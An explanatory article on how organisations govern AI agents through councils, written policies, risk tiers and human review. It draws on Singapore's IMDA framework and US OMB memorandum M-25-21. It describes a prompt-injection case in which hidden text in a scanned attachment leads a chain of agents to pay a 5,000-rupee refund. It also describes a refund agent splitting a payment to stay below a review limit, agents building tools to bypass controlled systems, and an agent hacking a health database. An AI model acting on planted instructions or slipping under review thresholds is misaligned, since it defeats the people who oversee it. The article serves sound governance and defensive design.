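# AI governance councils: central control of AI agents through written policies and human review

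## What is an AI governance council, and what does it decide?

An AI governance council is the central body that sets an organisation's policies on artificial intelligence and decides which AI systems may be used, or oversees that decision. Companies, public agencies, hospitals and AI laboratories have such bodies, which may also be called committees, boards or steering groups. The systems a council considers include AI agents, which pursue a goal over several steps and act through tools, such as sending email, changing records or making payments. Once a council allows an agent into use, the agent can take thousands of actions that the council's members will never see. Other people, often staff in the department that uses the agent, check some of those actions.

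### The council and its written policies

*Creating an AI Council* (Gatimu), Microsoft's guide for organisations adopting its Copilot assistants, describes a body that defines AI policy, reviews and approves the projects that business units propose, and monitors the systems in use. A core team from management, law, compliance, risk, technology and human resources does the daily work. Senior executives act as sponsors who approve the budget and endorse the team's recommendations, and outside experts advise on particular questions. The council may handle every approval itself or delegate routine ones to business units. Gatimu also wants the council to promote AI inside the organisation. That advice comes from a company that sells AI, and a duty to promote AI gives the council a reason to approve the projects it reviews.

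A written policy is a rule that the council adopts in advance and applies to many cases. It may forbid a use outright, require certain tests before release, or set the largest payment an agent may make alone. A law firm's note on Mondaq divides the work among three groups. Decision-makers adopt the policies, define the agent's goals, prohibit some uses and decide how staff escalate problems. Product teams turn those directives into a working system, test it and monitor it after release. Frontline employees who use the agent's output report what goes wrong.

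### What counts as an agent

There is no consensus on the definition of an agent, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) offers a precise definition for agents built on language models. Such an agent receives a task in ordinary language and carries out a sequence of actions, and the model determines during the run which actions to take, in what order, and how many. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same thing as a cycle in which the agent gathers context, takes an action, observes the outcome and starts again. A fixed workflow, in which a programmer has specified every step, does not work this way, nor does a chatbot that answers one question.

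An agent's action space and autonomy level determine how much it can do. The action space is the tools and systems it can use, including whether it can only read a database or also write to it. The autonomy level is how much it may do without a person's consent. IMDA describes four degrees of human involvement. In the most restrictive, a person approves every step. In the next two, a person approves only significant steps, such as any payment, or only critical ones, such as a payment above a set amount. In the least restrictive, the agent acts alone and people may audit its work afterwards. The two properties vary independently, so an unsupervised agent can do little damage if it can only read a product catalogue.

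A hypothetical retailer uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent reads customers' messages, checks their orders and issues refunds. It makes 2,000 decisions a day, of which 100 (5%) concern amounts above $100. Its action space covers the message inbox, the order records and the payment system. Its autonomy level depends on the council's written policy. A rule that a person must consent to every refund above $100 would put the agent at IMDA's third degree.

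### A rare decision and a constant one

Release approval is the decision that an agent may go into use. The council, or someone acting on its authority, makes this decision before the agent is first used and again after each material change, which is a change to the agent's model, tools, data or purpose large enough to require a new decision. In an output review, a person checks what a released agent proposes, produces or has done. If the agent must wait for that person's consent before acting, the output review is also an action approval.

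The council makes far fewer decisions about an agent than reviewers make about its requests. Suppose the retailer makes four material changes to its refund agent in the first year. The council decides about the agent five times, counting the initial decision. In the same year the agent makes 730,000 decisions, and if every refund above $100 needs consent, reviewers get 36,500 requests. Council members might spend an afternoon on a decision, while a reviewer with 100 requests a day, and perhaps other duties, has minutes for each.

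The council and the reviewer also work from different information. The council has a description of the agent's purpose, a list of its permissions and the test results, and it makes its first decision before the agent has dealt with any real customers. It cannot predict that a particular refund will be wrong. The reviewer can see the customer's message, the order and the amount of that refund, but is in no position to judge whether the retailer should let software issue refunds at all, or whether the error is one of many like it.

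If the council overlooks a flaw, the agent can repeat it in every similar case until someone reopens the approval, whereas a
 reviewer's oversight loses the retailer the value of one refund, though a tired reviewer may overlook many. The phrase "human in the loop" hides this difference, because an organisation can use it truthfully whether a committee met once or an employee approves each payment. Neither arrangement can replace the other, because even careful reviewers cannot make up for giving an agent access to a payment system it should never have had, and a sound release approval does not ensure that every later refund is correct.

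### Where the idea came from

Councils borrow from research ethics committees, bank model-risk committees and corporate AI ethics boards. Research ethics committees contributed the power to refuse work before it begins. Under the US rule, HHS's *IRB review of research* (2020), a committee may approve a study, require changes or disapprove it. It must give written reasons for a refusal and let the researcher respond. Many studies come back for review at least once a year, and researchers must report proposed changes and wait for approval unless a change removes an immediate hazard. A full meeting needs at least one member whose main concerns lie outside science. Banking contributed "effective challenge", a guiding principle of the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). It means critical review of a model by objective, informed people who have the incentives,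 competence and influence to get it changed. The guidance also asks banks to consider the combined risk of their models, since models that share data or assumptions can fail together. Corporate AI ethics boards brought oversight of releases into AI companies, but their history also shows that management can ignore a board. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) credits DeepMind's internal review committee with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It also recounts how nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, the maker of Taser weapons, resigned after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting the board.

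### Why agents strain governance built for answers

Banking has perhaps the longest practice in governing models, but its model-risk committees developed around models that don't act on their own output. A credit model, for example, estimates the chance that a borrower will default, and a loan officer or a separate system acts on the estimate. In April 2026, US bank regulators, including the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, and it excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. The regulators plan to ask the industry for information on both.

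*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes an assistant, which supports a decision that a person then carries out, from an agent, which takes the person's place within a defined scope. The person is left to design that scope and handle the exceptions. In a worked case from the same text, an Indian state revenue department uses three agents to handle citizens' grievances. One reads the complaint and its attachments, another looks up the records and drafts a response, and the last updates the file and can refund fees of up to 5,000 rupees. A citizen attaches a scanned document containing text that a person cannot see but the model can read. The hidden text says that the matter was settled in the citizen's favour and instructs the reader to refund 5,000 rupees and close the file. The intake agent summarises the attachment accurately. The drafting agent treats the summary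 as part of the official file and requests the refund, which the last agent has the tools to pay. No component malfunctioned, but a piece of evidence became an order that looked more official each time one agent passed it to the next.

In that case someone planted the instruction. Harm can also come from a combination of steps that would each pass inspection alone. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a customer database and then sends an email outside the company. Both steps may be routine, but together they may leak confidential data. In another of their examples, a bank keeps its advisers and traders apart, as the rules on confidential deals require. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, yet confidential information may have passed from the advisers' side to the traders'.

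The invented refund agent could do something similar without an attacker. A customer asks for $240 back on an order of three items, and the agent issues three refunds of $80. The retailer's policy requires a reviewer's consent for anything above $100, but each refund is below that limit, so the agent pays out the full $240 without review.

Kaptein and colleagues argue that a council cannot reliably find such sequences by testing before release, because the same agent with the same task may take a different route on each run. The language model chooses its tools as it goes, and the authors have seen runs ranging from a handful of steps to thousands. Agents also delegate to one another, and an agent that can write code may build itself a new tool, such as a short program that sends email without passing through the email system the organisation controls. Tests before release therefore cover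 only a sample of what the agent might do. The argument is conceptual and the paper reports no experiments, so it shows that harmful sequences can pass step-by-step checks but not how often they do.

Errors can also spread from one agent to another. In IMDA's example, one agent in a supply chain invents a stock figure, and the agents after it order far too much or too little. IMDA revised its framework on 20 May 2026, four months after publishing it. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the revision added case studies on systems of several agents and on agents from outside suppliers.

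### How common councils and agents are

Agents have spread fastest in large organisations. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion said their organisations were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share was essentially unchanged at 22%. The figures come from a survey of 1,719 people that McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, ran in May and June 2026. An organisation counted as scaling agents may be doing so in only one department, and the shares for single functions are lower. The highest in the same survey was 12%, for IT, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* (2026).

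Estimates of how many organisations have an AI governance council differ widely. Cisco's *2026 Data and Privacy Benchmark Study* reports that three in four organisations had a dedicated AI governance committee. Cisco, which sells networking and security products, commissioned the survey, and more than 5,200 IT and security professionals with data privacy responsibilities in 12 countries answered it in September 2025. The *AI Governance Profession Report infographic 2025* puts the figure at 39%. It accompanies the *AI Governance in Practice Report 2025*, which the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) produced with Credo AI, a seller of AI governance software. According to Captain Compliance's *Unveiling the Future of AI Governance*, more than 670 professionals in 45 countries answered that survey in spring 2024. Some of the gap may reflect growth over the intervening year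 and a half, but the surveys reached different people, so the two figures don't establish a trend.

The share of the largest American companies with an AI committee is similar to the share in Cisco's survey. Fortune's *AI governance becomes board mandate operational reality lags* (2025) reports on a survey of 300 senior leaders at Fortune 500 companies, published by Sedgwick, a claims-administration firm. Seventy per cent said their company had an AI risk committee, 41% that it had a dedicated governance team, and 14% that it was fully ready to deploy AI. Confidence was also low in Cisco's survey, where only 12% of organisations called their committee mature and proactive. Of the committees in that survey, 57% included someone from IT and 35% included someone from legal, risk or compliance.

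Written policies may be less common than committees. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, polled more than 3,400 people in those fields. Of these, 38% reported a formal AI policy, up from 28% the year before, and 25% said their organisation had no active policy. ISACA and Cisco surveyed different people, so the difference between their figures proves little, but together they suggest that a fair number of councils decide cases without a formal policy.

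## Who should hold the authority, the centre or the business units?

An organisation that sets up a council must still choose which decisions the council will make itself. It can send every proposed agent to the council, let business units decide under central policy, or adopt a hybrid in which the council writes the policy and decides only the high-risk cases. Spink and Davis (2025), of the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, compare the three in *Designing AI Governance Structures*, drawing on surveys, a regulator's findings and the institute's dealings with companies. Their comparison is informed judgement, as they did not measure which arrangement leads to the fewest failures.

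### Three places for the decision

A council that decides every case can apply one standard to all of them. The same few lawyers and security specialists run the same checks on the retailer's refund agent and a recruitment agent, and senior managers can learn which agents the organisation is running by asking one body. But deciding every case centrally is slow. NASA reported 425 AI uses for 2025, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, and its AI board plans to meet four times a year. If the board decided every use, it would have to settle more than 100 at each meeting. Council members also know less about a department's work than the department does, and may not know, for instance, that false refund claims peak in January. If an agent fails, the department head can also point out that the council approved it.

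Business units that decide for themselves are quicker and know their own data, customers and staff. The manager who wants the agent also answers for its results. But standards drift apart, several teams solve the same problem separately, and executives may lose sight of what is in use. Separately approved agents can also combine badly. If the retailer's customer service department approves the refund agent and its marketing department approves another that sends vouchers to unhappy customers, a customer who complains once about a late parcel gets both a refund and a voucher. Both agents are sensible on their own, and neither department had any reason to look at the other's. The bank whose advisory agent passed a task to its trading agent had the same problem, with more at stake.

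Some evidence favours the centre, though it is weaker than it looks. Spink and Davis report that Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, reviewed 624 AI uses at 23 licensed firms in a 2024 report. The firms it judged most mature had taken a strategic, centralised approach, while the less mature ones had generally left decisions to existing local arrangements. But ASIC treated clear ownership, including an AI committee or council, as a mark of maturity, so the link is partly true by definition. ASIC also found that the success of local arrangements depended partly on the quality of the firm's existing risk management.

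Under the hybrid, the organisation keeps a single inventory of all its AI systems and sorts them into risk tiers that determine how much evidence and review each system needs. Business units approve low- and medium-risk systems within set limits. Spink and Davis want explicit, verifiable triggers for sending a case to the council, and suggest serious potential harm to customers, the use of sensitive data and the automation of significant decisions. They also advise against letting a delivery team be the sole approver of its own system. AstraZeneca, the drug company, has a board that reviews and approves high-risk uses and a consultancy service that advises teams informally, so they can get answers without starting a formal review.

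In a hybrid, most agents move quickly and the council has time for the dangerous ones, provided agents are sorted into the right risk tiers. Someone in the business unit usually does the first sorting and gains from a low rating. Even an honest rating can be wrong. Customer service could rate the refund agent as low-risk because no single refund is large, and overlook that the agent makes 730,000 decisions a year. So the council needs the power to review agents in any tier and move them to a higher one. It can only do that for agents it knows about, so a hybrid cannot work without a complete inventory.

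Size also matters. Central decisions take little effort in a small firm with three agents, and Spink and Davis find that smaller organisations tend to favour them. Large ones tend towards the hybrid, which seems right for agents in particular, since departments can judge their own tasks well but are poorly placed to see how their agents interact.

### How US federal agencies divide the decisions

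The US government has written its own division of authority into a memorandum, M-25-21, from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' management and spending. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires each large agency to convene an AI governance board. Its chair must hold the rank of Deputy Secretary, usually the second-highest in a department, or an equivalent one. The vice-chair is the Chief AI Officer, a senior official whom every agency must appoint to promote and oversee its use of AI. (Some titles have since changed. In September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to replace "AI" with "superintelligence" or "SI", though Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some still use the old term.)

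The same memorandum tells agencies to let trained officials accept risk "at the lowest appropriate level". Risk acceptance is a named official's recorded decision to go ahead despite the risk that remains after safeguards. OMB encourages agencies to choose the official who is accountable for what the system is meant to achieve, such as the head of a benefits programme. The strictest rules cover "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. The main decisions fall to these people:

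| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| How the agency coordinates and governs its use of AI | The board |
| Whether a use on OMB's presumed high-impact list really is high-impact | An agency official, who must notify the Chief AI Officer in writing if the answer is no; the Chief AI Officer may reverse that answer at any time |
| Whether a small pilot may run without all the required safeguards | The Chief AI Officer |
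| Whether to waive a required safeguard | The Chief AI Officer, who may not delegate the decision |
| Whether the impact assessment has gaps | A reviewer inside the agency who took no part in developing the system |
| Whether to accept the remaining risk | An official "at the lowest appropriate level" |

The two instructions fit together if the board makes rules and the official makes decisions. The memorandum does not require the board to approve individual uses. A Deputy Secretary has no time to study the test results of a claims-sorting tool, whereas the head of the programme knows how a wrong decision affects a claimant and the harm a month's delay does. A signature also identifies one person as responsible for the decision, which a committee's minutes rarely do. The result is an unusual hybrid. In the hybrid that Spink and Davis describe, high-risk cases go up to the centre. Under M-25-21,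 even a high-impact case can stay with the programme, and only exceptions such as waivers and pilots must go up.

The two instructions conflict when the programme head and the rest of the agency have different interests. Someone accountable for faster claims gets the credit for them, while the harm from wrong refusals may appear a year later in another office's appeals. As a counterweight, OMB requires an independent reviewer's comments to reach the official before sign-off. But the official can sign despite a serious objection and has no duty to tell the board. Bank regulators went further in 2011, writing that people who challenge a model need enough influence to get it changed.

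The Chief AI Officer also has no general veto. An agency must stop a high-impact use that lacks the required safeguards, so the Chief AI Officer can act against an official who skipped the testing, but an official who completed every step and then accepted a large remaining risk has broken no rule. Risks can also add up across offices. If ten programmes use the same supplier's model and ten officials each accept a modest risk, none of them has accepted the risk that the model fails in all ten at once. The Chief AI Officer, who maintains the inventory, could notice this pattern, and the board could set a limit, but OMB asks neither of them to do so.

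Much also depends on the official who decides that a use is not high-impact, because that decision removes most of the required safeguards. The centre can help by settling common cases in advance. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the federal personnel agency did this for hiring when it advised that AI that helps evaluate applicants is probably not high-impact.

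An agency could reduce these tensions and still comply with the memorandum, since OMB does not define "appropriate". The seniority of the person who signs could rise with the possible loss, which would still leave most decisions to the people closest to the work. At the retailer, the head of customer service might sign for an agent that could lose at most $50,000 a month before someone noticed, the finance director for anything above that, and the council's chair for any agent that shares a model or a payment system with several others.

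### Advice, veto or approval

A council may have the power to advise, to veto or to approve. Management can proceed against a council's advice, as Axon did with its plans for taser-equipped drones. Under a veto, a release goes ahead unless the council objects, whereas under an approval rule it waits until the council agrees. These two powers look alike in a charter but differ most when the council does nothing. If a meeting is cancelled, for example, an agent subject to a veto is released, while one that needs approval is held back. Schuett and colleagues warn that too high a quorum or majority requirement can bias a board towards inaction. Whether inaction is safe depends on which of these powers the board has.

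It is hard to give a council inside a company legal force. Schuett and colleagues point out that an external board can sign a contract that makes its decisions binding, though the company can still break the contract, and the worst legal result is liability. When they wrote in 2023, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram, was the only ethics board with binding power. External boards are also more independent, but they learn of events more slowly and depend on what the company tells them. An internal council hears more, but management can disband it. A council that governs a company's own agents needs daily access to projects and systems, so it almost has to be internal, and its power depends on the executives who back it.

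This makes it important to settle in advance who may overrule the council. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a company's directors might override an ethics board only with the same voting majority as the board reached. NASA (2025) set a simpler rule in the charter of its Artificial Intelligence Strategy Board, which predates M-25-21 by two months. The chair decides, a board manager documents every decision, and the decisions go to a higher body, the Mission Support Council, which also hears appeals. NASA expects appeals to be rare.

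Federal waivers leave an even fuller record. The Chief AI Officer must write down why following the rule would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and publish a summary. Risk acceptance needs only a signature on the impact assessment. The public can therefore learn that an official waived a small requirement, but may not learn that an official accepted a large risk within the rules. Companies would do better to record both kinds of decision, including who decided, why, and what advice they rejected. Otherwise, when an agent causes harm, they may be unable to tell whether the council missed the danger or a manager ignored its warning.

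The council's reporting line determines who settles its disagreements. If the council reports to the executive who runs the AI programme, its appeals go to the person who wanted the project. Schuett and colleagues favour a direct channel to the board of directors, ideally to its risk committee. Spink and Davis would give one senior executive ultimate responsibility for AI governance. The possibilities they name include the chief operating officer, the chief AI officer and the chief risk officer, who has the least to gain of the three from a quick release.

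### Seats, quorum and votes

Ethics boards usually have between 10 and 20 members, according to Schuett and colleagues. Larger boards can handle more cases and bring in more kinds of knowledge, but they have more trouble agreeing. Federal boards need members from many offices. M-25-21 lists IT, cybersecurity, data, budget, statistics, legal counsel, privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, plus procurement, human resources and others when relevant. The *Data and AI Governance Board Charter and Membership*, which the FTC (the US consumer protection and competition regulator) adopted in July 2025, names 11 seats. Most seats come with a particular post, so whoever becomes chief privacy officer, for example, also joins the board.

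That practice avoids much of the trouble that outside boards have had with appointments. Google closed its external advisory council one week after announcing it, following protests over two members. Schuett and colleagues conclude that a company should have a formation committee with enough time and expertise appoint the first members, and that a board is more independent if it picks later members itself. They would allow a member to be removed only by a special majority and for a special reason, never because of how the member decided a case. An internal council can hardly copy all of this, since its members are employees whose managers can move them to other jobs. It could still require the chair to explain in writing why a member was replaced.

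Voting rules vary. NASA's board takes no binding votes. Its chair, the Deputy Administrator, alone decides, and everyone else advises. This is quick and makes one person answerable, but objections count only as far as the chair lets them. The data board at the National Archives decides by majority and needs 60% of its voting members for a quorum. If a decision is necessary and too few members attend, the chair may make it alone. This lets the board act despite poor attendance, but gives the chair more power when fewer colleagues are there to disagree. An AI council that adopted this rule could let the full council confirm or reverse such decisions at its next meeting. The FTC's charter requires at least one meeting a quarter and has no rules on votes, quorum, conflicts of interest or appeals.

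The wording of a council's charter can change how many votes an approval needs. In a ten-member council, a majority of all members is six votes. If the charter counts only those present and seven attend, four people could approve an agent for the whole company. A quorum based only on numbers can also be met without the expertise a case needs. The retailer's council might reach its quorum with people from sales, marketing, product and IT, and approve a payment agent with no lawyer or risk officer present. Research ethics committees avoid a similar gap by requiring a non-scientist at full meetings. A council could likewise refuse to decide on high-risk agents unless someone from legal or risk attends.

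### When builders sit as judges

There are good reasons to include product heads on the council. They know what an agent can do, which safeguards would severely limit it and which would barely affect it. They are also more likely to follow rules they helped to write. Federal boards include them in some form. NASA's board includes the heads of its mission directorates, or their deputies or senior designees. The FTC's three main bureaus have seats on its board, and M-25-21 requires boards to include officials who implement AI in program offices when relevant. But product heads also want their projects approved, and their budgets or bonuses may depend on it.

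Recusal is the common remedy for conflicts of interest. UNE, an American university, revised its *AI Governance Committee Charter* in August 2026. The charter requires members to disclose any conflict of interest over AI suppliers or projects and to stay out of the discussion and the decision. Including suppliers is useful because a member with shares in a software company has a conflict even when another department proposes buying from it.

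Recusal works less well when many members have projects of their own. If a council of nine includes four product heads and one steps out, the other three hold three of the eight remaining votes. Each expects to bring a proposal soon, so they may go easy on one another even without an agreement to do so. Strict recusal also removes the person who could best explain the agent. A better rule for such a council would let product heads present evidence, answer questions and vote on general policy, but not vote on any release. NASA's charter goes further and gives no member a vote.

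Conflicts built into a job are harder to resolve, because the official can't withdraw from every case. One person at the FTC is chief information officer, chief data officer and chief AI officer. At the US health department, the acting chief information officer is also acting chief super intelligence officer, according to GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*. Combining roles saves money and reduces the need for officials to coordinate, and OMB allows it. But Spink and Davis warn of a conflict when the same IT team both introduces AI and oversees it.

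The federal vice-chair has a similar conflict even without a second job, because OMB expects Chief AI Officers both to champion AI and to oversee compliance with the risk rules. Engadget's *The White House wants federal agencies to maximize the use* reports that the White House called them "change agents and AI advocates" and promised no "new layers of approvals". *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) also describes an administration focused on faster adoption. An advocate can still be an honest overseer, but an agency that wants a sceptic on its board will have to find one elsewhere, perhaps among the privacy and civil rights members. Gatimu also wants a company's council to be independent, but offers no rule on conflicts of interest to ensure this.

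### A new council or an existing committee

An organisation may not need a new body to govern AI. A risk, data or security committee already has members, a budget and a reporting line to senior management, and it can weigh AI risks against the organisation's other risks. OMB lets agencies use existing bodies as their AI boards. Spink and Davis consider this reasonable where AI use is limited and low-risk, the existing committees work well, and everyone agrees which executive is in charge. For a small firm, using an existing committee may be the only practical choice.

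They also observe that many organisations end up with this arrangement because nobody decided otherwise. They cite a 2025 Australian survey in which 77% of organisations thought themselves capable of building responsible AI systems, but only 25% had clearly assigned the roles for it. An inherited committee also sees AI through its own speciality. A privacy team will spot personal data in the refund agent's inbox but may not ask whether the agent pays the wrong people. An IT committee may treat the agent like ordinary software and expect it to behave in use as it did in testing.

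A new council can bring together the missing expertise and provide one place to submit every proposal. It also takes time, may duplicate other reviews and can become a bottleneck. Spink and Davis cite a survey in which organisations with an AI committee reported fewer problems in developing AI systems. But organisations with larger AI governance programmes are more likely to have such a committee, so their greater resources may explain the difference. The Australian Tax Office began with its existing risk and strategy committees, then decided that it needed stronger oversight and added a committee for data and analytics.

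The US General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, had its existing data governance board also serve as its main AI governance body, under a GSA directive, and put a specialist team beneath it. According to GSA's *Artificial intelligence compliance plan*, the board sets policy and risk thresholds, while the AI Safety Team looks for risks and carries out internal audits. The Chief AI Officer chairs the team, which includes a representative from every principal board member's office. The Chief AI Officer also defines categories of AI that do not have to go to either body. By October 2026, GSA was describing the structure as an SI Governance Board, which makes decisions, and an SI Oversight Committee, which writes the risk criteria and handles new proposals.

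The case for a new council is stronger in an organisation that plans to use many agents, because few existing committees have experience of software that chooses its own actions. Spink and Davis recommend one for most organisations that invest heavily in AI, even if the council is temporary and its work later passes to the ordinary risk committees. Temporary bodies tend to become permanent unless someone sets an end date. Under NASA's charter, the board expires in January 2029 unless the Mission Support Council extends it, and a review is due at the halfway point.

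## What must a written policy say before a case can be decided by it?

Singapore's January 2026 guidance on AI agents stresses that humans are ultimately accountable, according to the digital ministry's launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). A council could adopt that principle unanimously and still split over the retailer's refund agent. One member might think a yearly audit is enough, while another wants a person to approve every payment, and both could cite the principle in support. Before the council can decide the case, someone has to turn the principle into a policy, and the policy into a requirement that a tester can check.

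### From a principle to a testable clause

The principle leaves open which humans are accountable, and for what. A policy fills those gaps by assigning duties. At the retailer, a named manager might answer for each agent that pays out money, and a person might have to consent to large payments before the agent makes them. An auditor could now look up the manager's name, but couldn't tell whether $150 is large. A requirement supplies the number. The retailer's first draft might read:

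> The agent may issue refunds of up to $100 automatically. Larger refunds need action approval.

A tester can check this by requesting refunds of $100 and $101. The agent should pay the $100 at once and hold the $101 until a reviewer approves it.

An agent could pass that test and still split a $240 refund into three of $80. The draft also leaves out vouchers, and it has no provision for the night, when no reviewer is at work. A second draft deals with all of this:

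> The agent may issue a refund automatically if all refunds on the same order, including this one, total no more than $100. Any other refund needs action approval from a customer service supervisor. The agent must not pay until a supervisor consents. Vouchers, store credit and replacement goods count as refunds at their retail value.

Now the agent can pay $80 once, but another $80 on the same order would bring the total to $160 and has to wait for review. The rule for absent supervisors follows IMDA's recommendation to deny an agent's action by default when human supervisors are unreachable or no approval policy covers the action. A customer who spreads a purchase over three orders can still collect $80 on each. Counting refunds by customer would prevent this, but it would also send reviewers more requests from honest regular customers.

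The $100 limit can't be derived from the principle. A lower limit would send reviewers more requests, and a higher one would let the agent lose more on each mistake. A limit on single refunds also does little to control the daily total. The agent makes 1,900 decisions a day on amounts up to $100, so a flaw that made it pay $100 every time would cost $190,000 in a day. A case study in IMDA's framework describes a remedy used by Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company that runs its payroll with an agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director authorises a maximum bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. If the retailer's automatic refunds usually came to $57,000 a day, a daily ceiling of $65,000 would cut the worst case by about two-thirds.

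### What the policy has to settle

The refund clause works only if other parts of the policy define its terms and cover what it leaves out. The retailer might settle them like this:

| What the policy must settle | The retailer's answer |
|---|---|
| What counts as an agent | Any software in which a model chooses which actions to take, including agents inside products from suppliers |
| Risk tiers | Three, based on impact, reversibility and access |
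| Autonomy levels | Four, from consent to every step to audit afterwards; the inventory records each agent's level |
| Permitted tools and data | Only those that the release approval lists |
| Banned uses | No agent may close a customer's account or discipline an employee |
| Evidence required for release | Set by tier; for the highest, results from 1,000 past cases and from attempts to get round the limits |
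| Who may grant a waiver | The council's chair, in writing, for at most 90 days |
| What counts as a material change | A new model, tool, data source or purpose; a higher autonomy level or spending limit; new instructions that could change who gets paid |

The definition of an agent determines which systems the policy covers. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines agents to include systems made of several sub-agents and the software that coordinates them. That definition would make it hard for a team to present one agent as five small tools. A fixed script that issues refunds is not an agent, but a faulty one can lose just as much money. The retailer could apply its payment limits to all software that pays customers, so teams would gain less by calling an agent a workflow.

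IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires and, as a rule of thumb, no permission that its human user lacks. The refund agent needs to read orders but not the staff payroll. Bans are also easier to apply when they name an action. Bank of Singapore uses agents to draft memos on the sources of customers' wealth, but the system is not allowed to make credit, onboarding or risk decisions. A tester can check whether the system follows that rule, but could not check a ban on "unethical use" until someone had defined the term.

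For evidence, IMDA suggests testing whether the agent completes its task, follows procedures, uses the right tools in the right order and handles errors. In October 2026 it added a starter kit for such tests, covering both the outcome an agent reached and how it got there, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*. The council still needs to set a pass mark for its own agents. If the policy required only that an agent be "tested for reliability", a team could comply by submitting ten successful refunds.

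Material changes are hard to define. IMDA suggests a light review for minor changes, such as refinements to the prompt (the agent's written instructions), and a full review for a new model or a change in autonomy. But IMDA also names an agent's instructions as one of the two main things its autonomy depends on. If someone adds "be generous with loyal customers" to the refund agent's prompt, different customers get refunds even though the model, tools and data stay the same. The retailer's definition therefore includes some changes to instructions, but not corrections to spelling.

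### Singapore's framework

IMDA's guidance has four dimensions. Under the first, "assess and bound the risks upfront", organisations should decide whether a task suits an agent, since a fixed workflow may do it better, and then limit the agent's tools, autonomy and area of impact. The second is to make humans meaningfully accountable by dividing duties among decision-makers, product teams, security staff and users, and by deciding when a person must give approval. The third is technical controls and processes, which cover design, testing, gradual release and monitoring. The fourth is end-user responsibility, which means telling people what an agent may do and training the staff who work with it, partly so that they can still do the job when the agent fails.

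The framework's risk factors are the part that a policy can use most directly. Some affect how bad a failure would be:

- how much error the field tolerates
- whether the agent can reach sensitive data
- whether it can reach external systems
- what it can change, and how wide its range of actions is
- whether people can reverse its actions

Other factors affect how likely a failure is: the agent's autonomy, the complexity of its task, its exposure to external systems, its dependence on an outside supplier and the complexity of the whole system. External systems appear in both groups because an agent with web access can leak data to other sites and pick up hostile instructions from them. IMDA added the supplier and system complexity factors in version 1.5, a May 2026 revision that drew on feedback from more than 60 companies.

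The refund agent scores high on impact because it handles personal data and makes payments. Its task is fairly simple, which lowers the likelihood of failure, but it reads messages from strangers, which raises it. IMDA gives no weights or thresholds for combining these judgements, so two careful assessors could agree on every factor and still disagree on whether the council should review the agent. Under the framework, each organisation also decides how much remaining risk it can tolerate. That is sensible for guidance meant for both banks and small software firms, but it means a council can't adopt the document as its policy and start deciding cases.

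The law does not fill the gap either. Singapore has no legislation specifically on AI and relies on sector guidance alongside its data protection law, as Mayer Brown's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* (2026) explains. When asked about this in October 2026, after an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian health database, ministers said that existing rules apply to agents but that the government was reviewing how to strengthen them, according to The Business Times' *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*. The digital minister, Josephine Teo, wanted limits to depend on how sensitive the data and systems are, how autonomous the agent is, and how severe and remediable the harm would be. The government was considering stricter testing and tighter deployment controls for high-risk uses, as CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*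 reports.

### Risk tiers and autonomy levels

A tier table supplies the thresholds that IMDA leaves out. The retailer's might look like this:

| Tier | Impact: worst plausible loss in a month | Reversibility | Access | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under $5,000 | Staff can undo every action within a day | Reads public or internal data, but no personal data | The business unit approves release; the agent may act alone |
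| 2 | $5,000 to $50,000 | Staff can undo most actions, at some cost | Reads personal data or changes internal records | The business unit approves release after an independent check; a person consents to significant actions |
| 3 | Over $50,000, or harm to someone's health, job or legal rights | Staff cannot undo some actions | Moves money or acts on systems outside the company | The council approves release and sets limits above which a person must consent |

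An agent goes into the highest tier it reaches in any column. Averaging the columns would let harmless access offset a severe impact. An agent that answers questions from the product catalogue is in tier 1, and one that reads customers' messages and drafts replies for staff to send is in tier 2. The refund agent is in tier 3 in all three columns. Even with a daily ceiling of $65,000, it could lose more than $50,000 in a day, some of that money would be unrecoverable, and it makes payments. The table measures losses by the month, so the small size of each refund doesn't lower the rating.

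The table's three risk columns leave out autonomy, although IMDA treats it as a risk factor. If autonomy counted towards the tier, a team could get a low rating by promising that staff would approve every action, then ask for the agent to have more freedom once it was in use. The retailer therefore rates what the agent could do unsupervised, and sets its autonomy level afterwards.

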